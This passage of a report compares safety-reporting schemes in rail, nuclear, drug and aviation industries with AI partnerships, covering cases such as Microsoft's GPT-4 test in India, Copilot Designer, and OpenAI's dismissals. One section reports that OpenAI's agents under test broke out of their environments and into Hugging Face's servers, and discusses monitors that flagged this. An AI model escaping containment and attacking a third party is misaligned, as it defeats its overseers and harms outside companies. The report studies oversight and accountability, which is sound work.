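Two of the companies tried partial pilots. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot at three terminals of a large freight railway. Workers did not trust the pilot, partly because they had seen the company start other safety initiatives and drop them after a year. This one was also planned to last a year, though the company later extended it to about 18 months. Training took place over two days between jobs, so anyone who was off work missed it.

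Each terminal had its own review team, and the teams shared little information. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and fixed it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked whether other terminals had the same problem, the team said they probably did, but it had not proposed a wider fix. If a fix can fail to spread within one company, two partner firms with separate review teams should expect the same.

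Voluntary protection can also disappear during a dispute. Rail unions at Amtrak temporarily withdrew from C3RS during difficult contract negotiations and had not rejoined when a train hit a track crew in 2016. Staff most need a safe way to report during such disputes, though nobody can show that a report would have prevented the crash.

### Contractors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead holds one company responsible for how all the others treat their staff. It licenses a company to operate each civilian nuclear plant, but contractors do much of the work, especially when the plant shuts down for refuelling. A regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, prohibits the licence holder, its contractors and subcontractors from retaliating against an employee who raises a safety concern. It also bans agreements that would stop an employee from going to the NRC.

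If a contractor breaks the rule, the NRC can penalise the licence holder and, in the worst case, suspend or revoke the licence. In 2007 it amended the rule so that it could also fine contractors directly. A 1996 NRC policy statement makes licence holders responsible for making sure their contractors' staff feel free to raise concerns.

If a contractor's welder tells the plant's owner about a bad weld and the contractor dismisses the welder the next day, the welder has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the contractor to reinstate the welder and pay the lost wages. The NRC can separately investigate the weld and the dismissal, and penalise either company, so the owner has good reason to ask questions before a contractor removes someone who has just raised a concern. At Hanford, which belonged to the Department of Energy and had no NRC licence, it was the customer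 who wanted Walter Tamosaitis removed.

Separate rules, 10 CFR Part 21, cover faulty parts. A supplier that discovers a possible defect normally has 60 days to evaluate it. Once a responsible officer learns that the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. Suppliers often don't know how a plant uses their parts. If a supplier cannot judge whether a fault is dangerous, it must tell the affected customers within five working days of reaching that conclusion, so they can evaluate the fault.

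This last requirement fits AI partnerships well. Under a similar rule, the tutor engineer's uncertainty about how the model behaves without the filter would be a reason to contact the developer quickly rather than wait.

The NRC receives a few hundred safety allegations a year from workers and others. Serious reactor accidents are so rare in the US that accident data cannot show whether the protection works. It does not always work. In 1996, after years of complaints about retaliation, the NRC ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut to bring in an outside firm to oversee how it handled employees' concerns.

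### Drug companies that share a product

Often one drug company holds the licence for a medicine and another sells it in some countries. A doctor whose patient has a bad reaction may report it to the company named on the box, but the licence holder still has to meet the legal deadline for telling the regulator.

In the US, a drug's licence holder has 15 calendar days to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A separate manufacturer, packer or distributor named on the label may send such reports to the licence holder instead, but only within five calendar days. In the European Union, the 15-day limit applies to all serious suspected reactions. That period starts as soon as anyone working for the licence holder, including a contractor, knows of an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected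 reaction.

Partners therefore sign safety data exchange agreements, which set out who sends what to whom and by when. Suppose a contracted sales representative in Spain hears on June 1 that a patient taking the medicine has liver failure. The licence holder must report the case by June 16. If the representative's firm passes it on within five days, the licence holder has ten days left to assess it. If the firm takes 12 days, the licence holder has only three, so it has a strong reason to train the representative and check that the firm reports on time.

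Partners usually also compare lists of the cases they have exchanged, for example monthly or quarterly. If one company sent 40 cases and the other received 39, they know a case went missing. This is probably the easiest of the methods described here for AI partners to copy.

The FDA alone receives roughly two million reports a year, most of them through drug companies. But deadlines only help once someone in the chain has recognised a case. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that inspectors had found about 80,000 reports from a Roche-sponsored US patient support programme that the company had not assessed for possible side effects. They included 15,161 deaths, though many of those patients may have died of their illness. Doctors and patients also fail to report most adverse reactions. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% went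 unreported.

Unlike AI companies, drug companies have an agreed definition of what counts as a case. Four facts are enough to start the reporting deadline, even if nobody knows yet whether the medicine caused the reaction. AI partners would have to write their own definition. If a deployer had to report every odd output, it could send the developer thousands a day, which would make the few that mattered hard to find.

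### The aviation hazard notice rule

An FAA rule published in April 2024 comes closest to a general duty to notify a partner. Airlines already had to run a safety management system under 14 CFR Part 5, and the rule extends that requirement to charter and air tour operators and to manufacturers that both design and produce aircraft, engines or propellers. Under section 5.57, a company that identifies a hazard in its operating environment must notify any connected firm that, to the best of its knowledge, could address the hazard or reduce the risk.

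For example, an airline's mechanics might keep finding cracks in the same bracket. The airline can replace the brackets, but only the manufacturer can redesign them, so the airline has to tell the manufacturer. The airline must keep a record of the message for at least 24 months. Covered companies also need a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal, so in principle a mechanic's report can reach the manufacturer's designers.

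The rule doesn't set a deadline for the notice or require the recipient to reply. It also doesn't directly bind suppliers that hold none of the relevant FAA certificates, although a different regulation requires manufacturers to have a process for suppliers to report faulty parts they have delivered. Airlines had until May 2025 to comply, and the other companies have until May 2027, so it is too early to look for an effect on accidents.

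Even without a deadline, the rule removes a common excuse for not contacting another company. An employee who wants to call can cite a legal duty, and a manager who refuses has to explain why it does not apply. The homework tutor's engineer has no similar duty to cite.

### Independence, deadlines, immunity and regulators

| System | Who receives the report | Deadline | Protection for the reporter | If a company ignores it |
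|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRAS | CIRAS, then the responsible company | About four weeks for a reply or plan | Identity withheld | CIRAS asks again |
| Aviation reports to NASA | NASA, then an organisation able to act | Five working days for screening; none for a fix | Identity removed; no FAA penalty for most honest mistakes | NASA cannot compel it |
| C3RS | NASA, then the railway's review team | None for a fix; 30 to 90 days to reach the team | Identity removed; no discipline or FRA penalty for covered events | NASA cannot compel it |
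| Nuclear rules | Employer, plant owner or the NRC | Two days to notify the NRC of a confirmed defect | Ban on retaliation, including by contractors | Fines or loss of licence |
| Drug safety agreements | The partner, then the regulator | 15 days for the most serious cases | Little, as most reports come from outside the firm | Inspections and penalties |
| Aviation hazard rule | The connected firm | None | Confidential channel inside each company | FAA can enforce the notice, but not a reply |

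No study has compared these features while holding everything else constant, so any ranking is partly guesswork. An independent recipient clearly helps people report, but it isn't enough. Multer and colleagues found that workers at member railways strongly trusted NASA's confidentiality. Workers in the later freight pilot were wary, even though NASA received their reports too. They were judging by their employer's record of initiatives that ended after a year.

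Immunity works best when the person reporting has made a mistake. It gives a pilot a reason to admit flying at the wrong altitude, but it doesn't help a mechanic who has followed every rule and is worried about someone else's design. The tutor engineer didn't switch the filter off, so they need protection from retaliation more than immunity from punishment.

Deadlines seem most useful for handing over a report, because a late message affects the recipient as well as the sender. They work less well for the fix itself, which may take a day or a year. CIRAS sensibly requires a plan with dates when a company can't finish in time.

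A regulator matters most for getting companies to take part. CIRAS manages without one because Network Rail is a dominant customer, and British track contractors have little choice about joining if they want to work for it. The big American freight railways have no such customer, and they stayed out. In AI, a developer could require its deployers and labelling firms to join a shared system, but none of them could require the developer to join.

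### Small teams and deliberate misconduct

Removing a name from a report does little to protect the reporter if only three people could have known about the problem. Review team members told Multer and colleagues that managers at very small railways could use the time of day or the type of job to work out who had reported an event. CIRAS leaves out identifying details, and where it cannot separate the concern from the person, it directs the person to another way to raise it. The tutor engineer would probably be in that position. If only three people at the company can read the filter's logs, a report that mentions the logs narrows the possible reporters to three, and a report that leaves them out may be too vague to act on.

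NASA holds railway reports for 30 days, which is one way to protect the identity of a reporter in a small group, but the hazard continues in the meantime. A month's delay may be acceptable for a confusing sign that has been there for years. The added anonymity would not justify that delay for a children's product with no filter or a model that a company plans to release within days.

These systems also suit honest mistakes and neglected hazards better than deliberate wrongdoing. The FAA's immunity excludes intentional violations, and C3RS does not protect workers who wilfully break the law. CIRAS says it has no interest in finding fault. It sends each report to a contact at the responsible company, and at a small firm that contact could be the manager who chose to leave the filter off until the contract started. NASA destroys the original reports, so it could not later produce a witness to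 prove that a company had known about a danger.

People who suspect a cover-up therefore need a separate route to someone with the power to investigate. British rail workers can use the rail regulator's anonymous whistleblowing service, which runs alongside CIRAS, as Mather (2025) noted in the parliamentary answer *Railways*. Australia links confidential reporting more closely to investigation. ATSB's *REPCON* describes a confidential rail scheme, open to contractors, run by the national transport accident investigator.

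## Safety concerns raised in AI partnerships

AI companies have no equivalent of CIRAS or NASA's reporting systems, so people worried about a product involving two companies have had to improvise. Five cases from 2022 to 2026 show what happened to some of them. These cases are public because someone talked to a journalist, wrote to officials or published a letter. Like accident inquiries, they can show how a concern fails to get results, but not how often that happens.

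### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had set up procedures in 2021 for their joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. The companies chose capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, and the board reviewed these documents. Microsoft then carried out a separate review of its own product.

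In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4. The US lawmakers Warren and Trahan (2024) pointed out in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the board had not approved the model. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker.

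Some of the first warnings came from the public. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about the company's chatbot. Microsoft later told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". Microsoft staff reading the forum might therefore not have known that a complaint could concern an unreleased OpenAI model, and the user had no way to tell OpenAI.

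OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. According to The New Yorker, as quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger thezvi, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When another director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

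These accounts don't make clear who at OpenAI knew what. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that nobody told its leadership about it at the time. Perhaps the staff who dealt with Microsoft knew and the executives did not, or OpenAI objected to a plan and never heard that Microsoft had gone ahead. In either case, a joint board should have had a record of the objection and of what Microsoft did next, and the directors should have been able to read it without relying on an informal tip.

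Before the Bing chatbot's wider launch in February 2023, OpenAI also warned Microsoft that putting an early model into Bing risked "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* attributes this account to a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, and within days it had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. The incident did little harm beyond embarrassment, but OpenAI's warning was correct and Microsoft alone had decided to launch.

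The test in India became widely known only in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the newspaper that the test had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that it had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article of April 2026, but Warren and Trahan had already recorded it in August 2024.

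Shaw may not have known. The test was more than a year old, and a small experiment on one country's users is easy to lose track of in a company the size of Microsoft. The companies' public statements had not helped. In October 2023, Microsoft named GPT-4 as a model that had been through the joint board's review, but did not mention that people in India had used an early version first. A shared list of every place where a model is running, including small tests, would have let a spokesperson check in a few minutes.

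The test came up again in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The testimony included the view that the model posed no large risk. That was probably right, since OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023 and no disaster followed. But the review was supposed to establish how risky the model was. A team that skips a review because the risk seems low is relying on a guess, and it may guess the same way about a later model that is dangerous.

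In court, former directors also criticised Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI on May 18. The jury was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict does not settle whether Microsoft should have waited for the board.

Microsoft could go ahead without the joint board's approval partly because it did not need OpenAI to switch the model on. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to use the models. The board could therefore veto a release only if Microsoft asked for approval. The wording of the approval rule may have made it easier not to ask, because a product team could persuade itself that a limited test was neither a "first release" nor a deployment. To prevent this, a joint board could define a release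 as the first time anyone outside the two companies uses the model, and give each company one of two keys needed to turn it on.

In 2024 Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI which models had to go to its "Deployment Safety Board", how the board made decisions, who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have said since then whether the joint board still meets. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced in February that the terms of their partnership had not changed since the previous October, but that does not establish whether the board is still active. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the company's own central process for checking products before release. If the joint board no longer meets, each company may now be reviewing only its own part of a shared product.

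### The engineer Microsoft sent to OpenAI

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent about three months trying to get someone to address the faults he had found in Copilot Designer, a Microsoft product that makes pictures from written descriptions using a version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones was especially worried that the product added harmful content nobody had asked for. When he typed only "car accident", some of the pictures included a sexually objectified woman. He also got violent images and pictures of under-age drinking.

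Microsoft at first advised Jones to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. OpenAI said in January 2024 that it had received his report on December 1, investigated it immediately and confirmed that the technique he described did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said the technique did not get past the filters in its own image tools either. Jones disagreed, so at least part of what he had found was in dispute from the start.

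In December Jones posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He later wrote to Microsoft's board that he had "reluctantly" deleted the post after a manager told him the legal team demanded it. After deleting it, he took his concerns to Washington state's attorney general and to US Senate staff. On March 6, 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, and to Microsoft's board. He wanted the company to withdraw the product until it was safer. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment further.

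Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's work testing its technology. It said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". It may well have done so, but an engineer told both to report a problem internally and to take it to OpenAI could reasonably conclude that neither company considers the problem its own.

Jones's own diagnosis suggests that OpenAI was the wrong place to send him, or at least not the only place. He thought the main fault was in OpenAI's model, but O'Brien reports him saying that people who made images with ChatGPT would not get the same results because OpenAI had put different safeguards around the model. If he was right, Microsoft could have protected its customers without waiting for a new model by improving its own safeguards, which OpenAI could not do for it. OpenAI could have tested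 the report against its own product, found nothing wrong and closed the case in good faith while Microsoft's customers kept getting the images Jones had reported.

A few days after the letters became public, CNBC reported that Microsoft had started blocking some of the prompts Jones had complained about, although "car accident" still produced disturbing images. Blocking a few words is a crude fix but was evidently a quick one, and Microsoft could probably have done it in December. The difference in March seems to have been that more people outside the company were watching.

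The legal team's demand is harder to judge, because companies have ordinary reasons to stop staff from publishing security flaws. A description of how to get round a filter can help people who want to misuse the system. Many firms keep a flaw secret for a fixed period while someone fixes it, but Microsoft apparently set no such period for Jones. If it had told him to delete the post and given him a date by which a named person would answer, he might never have written to the FTC.

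Jones's case also shows how an ordinary disagreement over risk can become something a regulator might handle. No law limits how many objectionable pictures an image tool may produce. But Jones also asked Microsoft to change the age rating of its Android app, which was listed as suitable for everyone, and the FTC handles misleading product descriptions. The tutor engineer from the earlier example might likewise do better to complain that the company had promised schools a filter than to argue that ten-year-olds need a stronger one.

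### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the New York Times report that revealed the employees' concerns on September 29.

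The emails suggest that the employees noticed a problem, reported it to people with the authority to act, and got a reply that gave a reason. This differs slightly from the newspaper's account, which said executives ignored the warning. As at Hanford, the employees needed someone who could weigh the hazard without also having to worry about the deadline, so a better hotline would not have helped them.

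In the weeks before the breach, OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The employees' argument would have been much stronger if someone had shown those signs to the executives who had rejected it. Managers who have rejected a concern have little reason to look for evidence that they were wrong, so a company could require someone to reopen a rejected concern whenever related incidents turn up.

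Better monitoring might have helped. On October 29, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). That would have been plenty of time to stop a test. However, OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what had happened, so they may do better on this breach than on the next one. It is also unknown how many other warnings the same executives received that year, and how many of those came to nothing.

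Outsiders had little chance of finding out about the emails. In August, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI in a letter whether it ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The two employees had had a similar concern. OpenAI referred him to its conference presentation, its blog post and the investigations by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, according to Casar's follow-up letter. Casar called the reply "insufficient" in a statement on September 2 and objected to the limited scope of the investigation. He and his colleagues later complained that the reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings.

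The published questions did not explicitly mention warnings. Anyone investigating an AI incident, including a partner company, could ask for every concern staff raised about the system in the previous year and how managers answered. Hugging Face would have had a strong interest in this information, because a decision OpenAI's executives made about their own schedule affected Hugging Face's servers.

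### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the same week that the New York Times report appeared. There is no public evidence that any of them had sent the emails about monitoring. On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which gives their side of the story:

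| Researcher | Relevant work | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood |
| Balesni | Worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | Directors and senior executives knew about the work; he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
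| Wang | Co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove the access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

The three also denied leaking information to the press about new kinds of models that would be harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their own work, and that nobody at OpenAI had asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for directors.

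OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and he added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

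More details emerged later in October. According to Constantin, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

The disappearing messages make the dispute harder for both sides to resolve. OpenAI could reasonably worry about conversations with an outsider that it couldn't check, particularly after a leak. But many people who work on sensitive subjects use disappearing messages as a precaution, and using them does not show what anyone wrote. The researchers can't produce the deleted messages to show that they were harmless.

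Another disagreement, over whether OpenAI's policies were clear, should be easier to settle. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say it was still developing them during an investigation without precedent. A dated copy of the rules on contact with METR, along with any instructions Korbak's managers gave him, would help a lot in showing who is right about his case. These documents would be less useful for judging Wang's case, since Wang's account concerns an email inbox rather than outside groups. OpenAI could have had good grounds for one of the three dismissals and poor grounds for another.

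The researchers allege that OpenAI's reasons for firing them were pretexts, which the company denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whether or not they broke a rule, the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues, who are not neutral witnesses, wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and were unsure what the company still allowed. If staff cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, the cautious ones will have fewer of them, and the evaluator will learn less.

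They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not formally end that work, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. An evaluator can still lose a good deal when its main contact leaves suddenly, including the contact's knowledge of which concerns are still open. METR had already published its report on the breach in August, but an evaluator in the middle of an investigation would need a second contact who has seen the same material.

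On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI seems not to have answered publicly by early December, three weeks after the deadline. It may have replied privately, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. Until it says more, outsiders cannot tell whether it fired the researchers for breaching confidentiality, for raising safety concerns, or for both.

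### Data workers at Sama

Workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama labelled text for OpenAI from late 2021. They read descriptions of abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter to detect such material, and took home about $2 an hour or less, according to a Time investigation published in January 2023. In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI.

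Sama told Time that its agreement for the pilot had not mentioned illegal content, but that after work began, OpenAI sent further instructions that referred to some illegal categories. Sama's team in East Africa raised concerns with Sama's executives "right away". Sama stopped the pilot and, within weeks, cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

OpenAI described the attempt to collect images of child sexual abuse as a miscommunication. It said it had never intended anyone to collect such images and had told Sama so as soon as it heard about the attempt. OpenAI confirmed that it had received 1,400 images but said it could not confirm what the material in question showed because it had not opened it. Neither company appears to have published the instructions.

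This was the quickest response of the five cases. Unlike the other four concerns, this one was about something plainly illegal, so executives did not have to weigh a technical argument, and Sama could stop the work without waiting for OpenAI to agree. If a labeller had instead noticed that the new filter would miss abuse written in Swahili slang, Sama could not have fixed the filter, its contract would probably not have required it to tell OpenAI, and the project would have gone on as before.

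The response helped the workers less. Most of the roughly three dozen people who labelled text for OpenAI moved to other projects and lost their bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material, while others lost their jobs. One worker told Time that managers had said they did not want to expose staff to such content again, and that the workers had replied that the work was how they provided for their families. Sama also dismissed some people for accepting OpenAI's request without proper vetting. The company removed the hazard within weeks, but a worker who saw colleagues lose pay or jobs might well decide not to report a concern next time.

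The claim that the team in East Africa spoke up comes from Sama, which was defending its own conduct. It is unclear whether the people who raised the concern were labellers or their managers, or what happened to them. In July 2023, four people who had worked on the OpenAI project themselves asked Kenya's parliament to investigate conditions at outsourcing companies. They said the work had harmed their mental health and that they had not received enough support. OpenAI had already told Time that Sama was responsible for its workers' pay and mental health care. When the workers made their request, Sama had already given up the contract, and Kenya's parliament had little power over OpenAI.

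## Who is covered by AI company policies and by law

In these cases, Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked for OpenAI, others worked for its supplier Sama, and Shane Jones worked for one of its partners. What a reporting policy promises people and which laws protect them can depend more on their employer than on how dangerous the problem is.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 12 (OpenAI, 2026) covers employees, agents, interns, its extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". A labeller at an outsourcing company is therefore covered. If OpenAI were the developer in the homework tutor example, the tutor engineer would not be covered, because the tutor company buys a service from OpenAI rather than providing one. Jones probably wouldn't have been covered either.

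OpenAI asks everyone the policy covers to report misconduct by suppliers and partners as well as by its own staff. But a footnote tells members of the extended workforce to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves an OpenAI employee or is an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". For example, a labeller might notice a supervisor filling in safety ratings without reading the model's answers. This involves no OpenAI employee and isn't an emergency, so the labeller has to first tell the labelling firm, which could lose the contract if OpenAI found out. OpenAI has good reason not to investigate every quarrel at a supplier, but faked safety ratings affect its own models.

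The footnote is in the part of the policy on misconduct. OpenAI treats AI safety concerns separately, defining them as good-faith concerns that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Anyone the policy covers can take these straight to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. The difficulty is knowing which kind of concern one has. An intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies is misconduct, while failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the rules for testing and controlling dangerous capabilities, is on the list of AI safety concerns. The faked ratings could be either, and the choice affects what happens next:

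| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Process | Investigation | Review with subject experts, "not considered a formal investigation" |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as an aim | No deadline |
| Update | Normally within 30 days | Notice when the review ends |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some types of concern | None mentioned |
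| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

A review suits disagreements over risk better than an investigation does. But Compliance can end a review by finding that the appropriate people made the decision, without determining whether the decision was safe. The two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had already reached senior executives, so a reviewer could have concluded that the right people had heard them and closed the matter.

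OpenAI also promises that people can go to outside authorities without telling it first. Its examples are all public bodies, including the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, and when it announced the policy it said its ban on revealing trade secrets still applied, except to legally protected disclosures. An OpenAI engineer whose manager refuses to warn a customer about a flaw may therefore be safer reporting it to the attorney general than telling the customer, even though the customer could fix it sooner.

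The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone, and anyone who retaliates could lose their job or contract with OpenAI. But if a labelling firm retaliates against one of its labellers and OpenAI ends the firm's contract, the labeller may be out of work too.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) compared OpenAI's policy with 13 recommendations it had made on the previous version. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. A company's policy does not necessarily give anyone a right to sue, and AIWI found no clear legal basis for enforcing OpenAI's promise not to retaliate. It also found no appeal process and no performance figures for the reporting channel.

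AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally. That is good advice, but one supporting figure is weaker evidence than it looks. AIWI cites research in which people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about 90% of retaliation cases even if doing so were no riskier than reporting externally.

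### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its whistleblowing policy was not public but that it expected to share more soon. It published a policy in December. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the document covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's policies on other misconduct were not public.

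People can report anonymously to Anthropic through software from NAVEX, a hotline company. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (at the time Jared Kaplan, a co-founder), or to its president if they concern the officer. A technical concern therefore reaches someone who understands it and has authority. But the officer may have helped make the decision in question, and the president is not a neutral outsider.

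Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members. The February 2026 version also encourages contractors to report, and provides for quarterly updates to the board. Contractors need more than encouragement, because the people most likely to punish them may work for another company. When the first version came out, AIWI thought it seemed to let research partners and evaluators use the reporting channel, but said the extent of their access still needed to be clarified.

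On its transparency page, Anthropic describes three routes for employees: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and the anonymous channel. Users can email a public address about safety problems and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The tutor engineer could write there too, but the page gives no deadline for a reply, and a careful report of a broken filter would go to the same inbox as all the jailbreak reports.

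Anthropic's suppliers must follow its Vendor Code of Conduct and hold their own suppliers to equivalent standards. Anthropic says the code covers legal compliance, labour and human rights, responsible sourcing, and data protection. Its summary of the code doesn't mention a duty to report hazards in a model. Adding one would be fairly easy, because the code's standards already extend to firms that have no direct contract with Anthropic.

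Anthropic has also promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI said no other frontier AI company had publicly made such a commitment. If Anthropic published the results, outsiders could begin to judge whether the reporting channel works.

### Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI

AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. These companies' contractors can't check from outside whether the policies cover them, though xAI's apparently covers only employees.

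Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta publish general codes of conduct. As listed companies, they must also give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. Microsoft's code for suppliers explains how to report a suspected violation to Microsoft and bans retaliation for doing so. These codes are more useful to someone who has seen bribery or harassment than to someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release, because they don't explain who would judge whether the model is too dangerous or who could delay its release.

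The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic did endorse California's AI safety law before it passed.

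AIWI cautions that its transparency ratings do not measure the quality of a company's protections or culture. OpenAI, for example, had the most comprehensive published policy when it dismissed the three safety researchers, but the policy did little to settle the dispute over why the company dismissed them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it.

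The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A homework tutor with no filter would fall far below this threshold.

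Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous internal channel for these employees. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the developer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This shift in the burden of proof could decide a case, because a dismissed employee rarely has access to the documents that show why a company acted.

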